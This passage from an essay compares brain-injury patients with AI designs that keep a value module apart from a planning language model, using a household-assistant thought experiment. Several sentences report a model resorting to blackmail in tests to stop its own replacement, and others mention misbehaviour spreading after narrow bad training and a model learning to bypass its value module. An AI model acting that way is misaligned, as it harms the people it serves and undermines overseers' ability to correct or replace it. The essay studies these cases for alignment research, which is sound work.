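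The calculation shows that evaluation has to begin early, but not that the network doing the search also has to do the evaluating. Suppose a chess program looks four moves ahead, with 30 moves available at each step. Searching everything means $30^4$, or 810,000, sequences. If an evaluator keeps only the three most promising moves at each step, 81 sequences remain. The evaluator can be a separate part of the program, as long as the search consults it at every step. The frame problem is therefore a good argument against a module that only checks finished plans, but a weak one against a module that guides a plan as it forms.

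Heylighen's argument also uses "value" to mean both relevance and morality. A burglar needs a good sense of what is relevant to plan a break-in, but that sense doesn't make him honest. When Xu and colleagues switched off the value neurons, the model's reasoning collapsed, which supports Heylighen's argument about relevance but not about morality.

Heylighen answers that language models absorb moral values along with knowledge. He argues that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest feeding it human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. This is probably true of most ordinary requests, and the values that models learn from text are a useful default, but they can fail. An early version of Claude sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests, and training another model on bad financial advice was enough to make it misbehave on other subjects.

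### Choosing badly or not choosing

The fifth premise implies bad choices. Edge's *Caring Machines* starts from the same patient, EVR, but predicts inaction. It argues that making a decision requires wanting one outcome more than another, and that wanting is a feeling. It concludes that a machine that can think but not feel would stay passive, like a severely depressed person who spends days in bed, and that people would have nothing to fear from it.

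The reassuring forecast of passivity fails. EVR put all his savings into a business against his family's advice, and Yu and colleagues' patients each made hundreds of choices. AI agents also act on long tasks, whether or not they feel anything.

The forecast of bad choices is better supported, but only for some kinds of decision. MJ, the patient whom Manohar and colleagues studied, could not order dinner but made better bets than healthy people. An AI like him might do well when results are quick and easy to count, and poorly when it has to weigh many different considerations. Its developers could easily miss the problem, because tasks with quick, countable results are also the easiest to test.

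### The argument for building them apart

The opposite argument also starts from the injuries:

1. Damage can impair people's values and spare their reasoning, so the brain keeps the two in distinct parts.
2. Healthy brains work.
3. Engineers can therefore build AI with values and reasoning in distinct parts, and inspect or repair one without disturbing the other.

*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* comes close to this view. It suggests recordings from the brain's valuation areas could help align AI models, because they might contain far more information than the preference ratings developers use now.

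The first premise goes beyond the evidence. The injuries affected how consistently people valued options, how they treated strangers and how well they used information about their situation. A region that helps with all of these is not simply where a person's values are. Recordings from it would probably mix signals about an option's worth with signals about the situation and the current goal, and researchers would have to separate them.

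The second premise is true, but healthy brains work with all their connections intact. They are evidence for a design whose parts constantly exchange information, not for one with a module that engineers can disconnect and study in isolation.

The conclusion makes two claims. The first is that engineers can build values and reasoning as separate parts, which Chen and colleagues' module already shows without evidence from neurology. The second, more useful claim is that separate parts would be easier to inspect and repair. The patients don't support this claim, because a part can be removed without anyone understanding what it represents. Neuroscientists know roughly which tissue EVR lost, but they still disagree about whether it represents value, task states or both.

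In an artificial network, valuing and planning can be separable even when the same neurons carry both. Suppose two neurons together carry the worth of an option, $a$, and the next step of a plan, $b$. The first neuron's activity is $a+b$ and the second's is $a-b$. If $a=3$ and $b=1$, the activities are 4 and 2, and the rest of the network recovers $a$ as half their sum and $b$ as half their difference. Switching off the first neuron changes the recovered values to 1 and −1, so both are wrong. But subtracting 3 from each neuron's activity leaves 1 and −1, from which the network recovers $a=0$ and $b=1$. This removes the worth and leaves the plan unchanged.

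In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) found this pattern in small networks trained on 11 tasks. The tasks included responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. The researchers scored how selectively they could damage each task, with 0 meaning no double dissociation. In one type of network, switching off individual neurons scored 0.00. Removing combinations of neurons, as in the example, scored up to 0.47.

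A double dissociation can therefore exist in a network where no single neuron looks specialised. To find the right combinations of neurons, Saha and colleagues had to know both tasks in advance and train a transformation to separate them. An engineer looking for honesty or fairness doesn't have a task defined that clearly. Even if the engineer found a combination whose removal made a model dishonest, they would not know what the model classified as honest.

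### What childhood injuries add

A third argument concerns when a system needs value signals rather than where they should be. The childhood injuries, with some support from the experiment by Gueguen and colleagues, suggest that people need value signals most while they are learning right from wrong. If the same is true of AI, developers should worry more about the quality of the signals during training than about whether a separate evaluator remains afterwards.

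This argument best fits current practice, because developers use a reward model during training and then usually remove it. It gives less support to add-on modules. Attaching one to a finished model would be like giving a working vmPFC to a man who had grown up without one. No patient case shows whether that would help, because nobody can perform the operation.

The weak point in the argument is that language models learn moral norms from text before they receive any reward. The two young Iowa patients must also have heard the rules many times, and that was not enough. But a language model is trained on far more language than they heard, and its training depends on predicting what people write. Heylighen reports that recent chatbots seem to reach the highest levels of Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which rank people by the reasons they give for a moral judgement.

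Text may thus be able to replace value signals as a source of moral knowledge. It may not be able to replace them as a source of good conduct, because EVR also gave good moral reasons and still behaved badly. Developers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same text, giving one feedback about values from the start and the other only at the end, and comparing how they behave under adversarial prompts. The essay predicts that the first copy's values would hold up better. The childhood cases make that prediction reasonable, but two closely studied people and a set of imagined scenarios cannot establish it for machines.

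### Three faults in a household assistant

Suppose an AI assistant runs a home. A language model makes plans and carries them out, and a separate value module scores each plan for harm. The residents ask the assistant to cut their monthly bills, and it finds three options. Cancelling a streaming service would save £12 and do no harm. Lowering the heating at night would save £20, with a harm score of 5. Cancelling the phone line would save £30, but one resident's emergency alarm depends on that line, so the module gives it a harm score of 100. Subtracting harm from savings gives 12, 15 and −70, so the assistant lowers the heating.

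The module could then fail in three ways.

| Fault | What the patients suggest | What the AI evidence suggests | Where neither helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The module is disconnected | Good advice, but slow or poor decisions in open-ended matters | The language model keeps working and does more harm | Whether the assistant had come to depend on the module |
| The module receives noise | Unsteady choices between close options, with a ranking underneath | Jumpy guidance works less well than smooth guidance | Whether the assistant would learn to ignore the module |
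| Another home's module replaces it | Nothing, because no such operation exists | Modules that read internal activity suit one model, while those that read text are easier to move | Which would win if the assistant's own values conflicted with the module's |

Without the module, an assistant that ranked plans only by savings would cancel the phone line. It would not hesitate for hours as EVR did, because it would still have a clear number to follow. An assistant that relied entirely on the module to rank plans would be closer to a chess program without an evaluation function, and might choose at random. Chen and colleagues' language models fit neither case, because they had some weak values of their own. With no module, they wrote fluently but gave in to most attacks.

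The patients are an uncertain guide to the effects of a sudden disconnection, because their brains had time to adapt. Yu and colleagues tested people between five months and almost 18 years after their injuries, with a median of about ten years. A frozen language model cannot adapt. Disconnecting its value module could also impair other parts of the system. When Xu and colleagues switched off value neurons in early layers, the dopamine neurons in later layers could no longer predict changes in value. An assistant trained with its module attached might also have learned to propose risky plans freely because the module always caught them. Without the module, it would then be more dangerous than a model that never had one.

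Small amounts of noise would do less damage. If noise moved each total by up to 10 points in either direction, streaming would sometimes beat heating, but the phone line would never win. That resembles the patients, whose choices varied most noticeably among items that were close in value. If the noise reached 100 points, the assistant would sometimes cut off the alarm, and doing so even once would be enough to cause serious harm.

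The effect also depends on the design. Chen and colleagues' module always corrects towards safety, so noise that reached only the risk score would change the strength of the correction but not its direction. The assistant would be needlessly cautious at some moments and unprotected at others. Rescaling the bridge tokens to a standard size also limits how far a faulty module can overwhelm the language model. A steady error is probably worse than noise, because random errors partly cancel out over many steps. In the blackmail experiment, a small but steady push towards desperation made blackmail much more common.

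A swapped module could work perfectly and still cause harm. The neighbours never use their phone line, so their module gives cancelling a phone line a harm score of 2. The total is now 28, and the assistant cancels the line. The module is working correctly by the neighbours' standards, so an inspector who checked only whether it was steady and well connected would find no fault.

That example assumes the module fits its new host. A module like Chen and colleagues', which reads one language model's hidden state, might not work at all with another model, or might give it only noise as guidance. A swap between closely related models could go better, since Xu and colleagues found that two models trained from the same base shared many value neurons. A reward model that reads finished text is the easiest to move, as long as it only chooses among drafts. But in Malik and colleagues' experiment,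 even good reward models often failed when used to train a policy from another lineage.

### Differences that change the conclusion

The patients had bodies and needs of their own, and their mistakes mostly hurt themselves. EVR lost his savings and his marriage. If the household assistant cancels the alarm line, the resident suffers and the assistant loses nothing. A person in EVR's position has the chance to learn from his own losses, but the assistant would need someone to tell it about the mistake.

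In the interview with Patel, Sutskever suggested that human emotions work in so many situations because they are simple, and that simple signals can still mislead, as hunger does where food is abundant. An engineer might want a value module to be simple for the same reason, but would have to choose its signals, since a machine has no hunger or pain to start from. Heylighen argues that a language model has no motive to protect itself because it has no needs of its own. The blackmail experiment makes that less reassuring, because a model with no body still acted to stop its own replacement, whether from something like a motive or by continuing a familiar kind of story.

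In a human brain, the vmPFC and the regions it serves adjust to each other from infancy, whereas Chen and colleagues trained their module to suit a language model that could not adjust to it. This makes a poor connection more likely in AI than in a healthy person. Developers could let the language model learn too, but it might then learn to bypass the module.

Training on human text, however, also gives the assistant values, so the module is not their only source. Disconnecting it would not leave a machine whose only goal is savings, unless someone had built it that way. In this respect, a disconnected assistant would resemble the patients injured as adults more than the two injured in childhood. But the text also contains blackmail, revenge and fraud, and what a model learns from it depends partly on later training.

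The ability to copy and edit AI makes the largest difference. A surgeon cannot restore EVR's frontal lobes to see whether his judgement returns, and nobody tested him thoroughly before the tumour. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) points out that removing part of a model is exact, verifiable and reproducible. A developer can run the same assistant on the same day's tasks with its module connected, disconnected, noisy or swapped, and then restore the original setup. Such experiments would be better evidence than the patients about what a separate module would do.

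A faulty module could also harm far more people than EVR's injury, which ruined one household's finances, because a company could install copies of the module in a million homes overnight.

The patients can still help developers decide what to test. EVR passed almost every office examination, where the questions were clear and his answers had no consequences for him, but he failed at work that lasted for months. A developer who tested the assistant only with short questions about right and wrong could make the same mistake as the professionals who declared EVR fit for work. A better test would leave the assistant in charge of a simulated home for a year, with money to spend, residents who change their minds, and an alarm that depends on the phone line.
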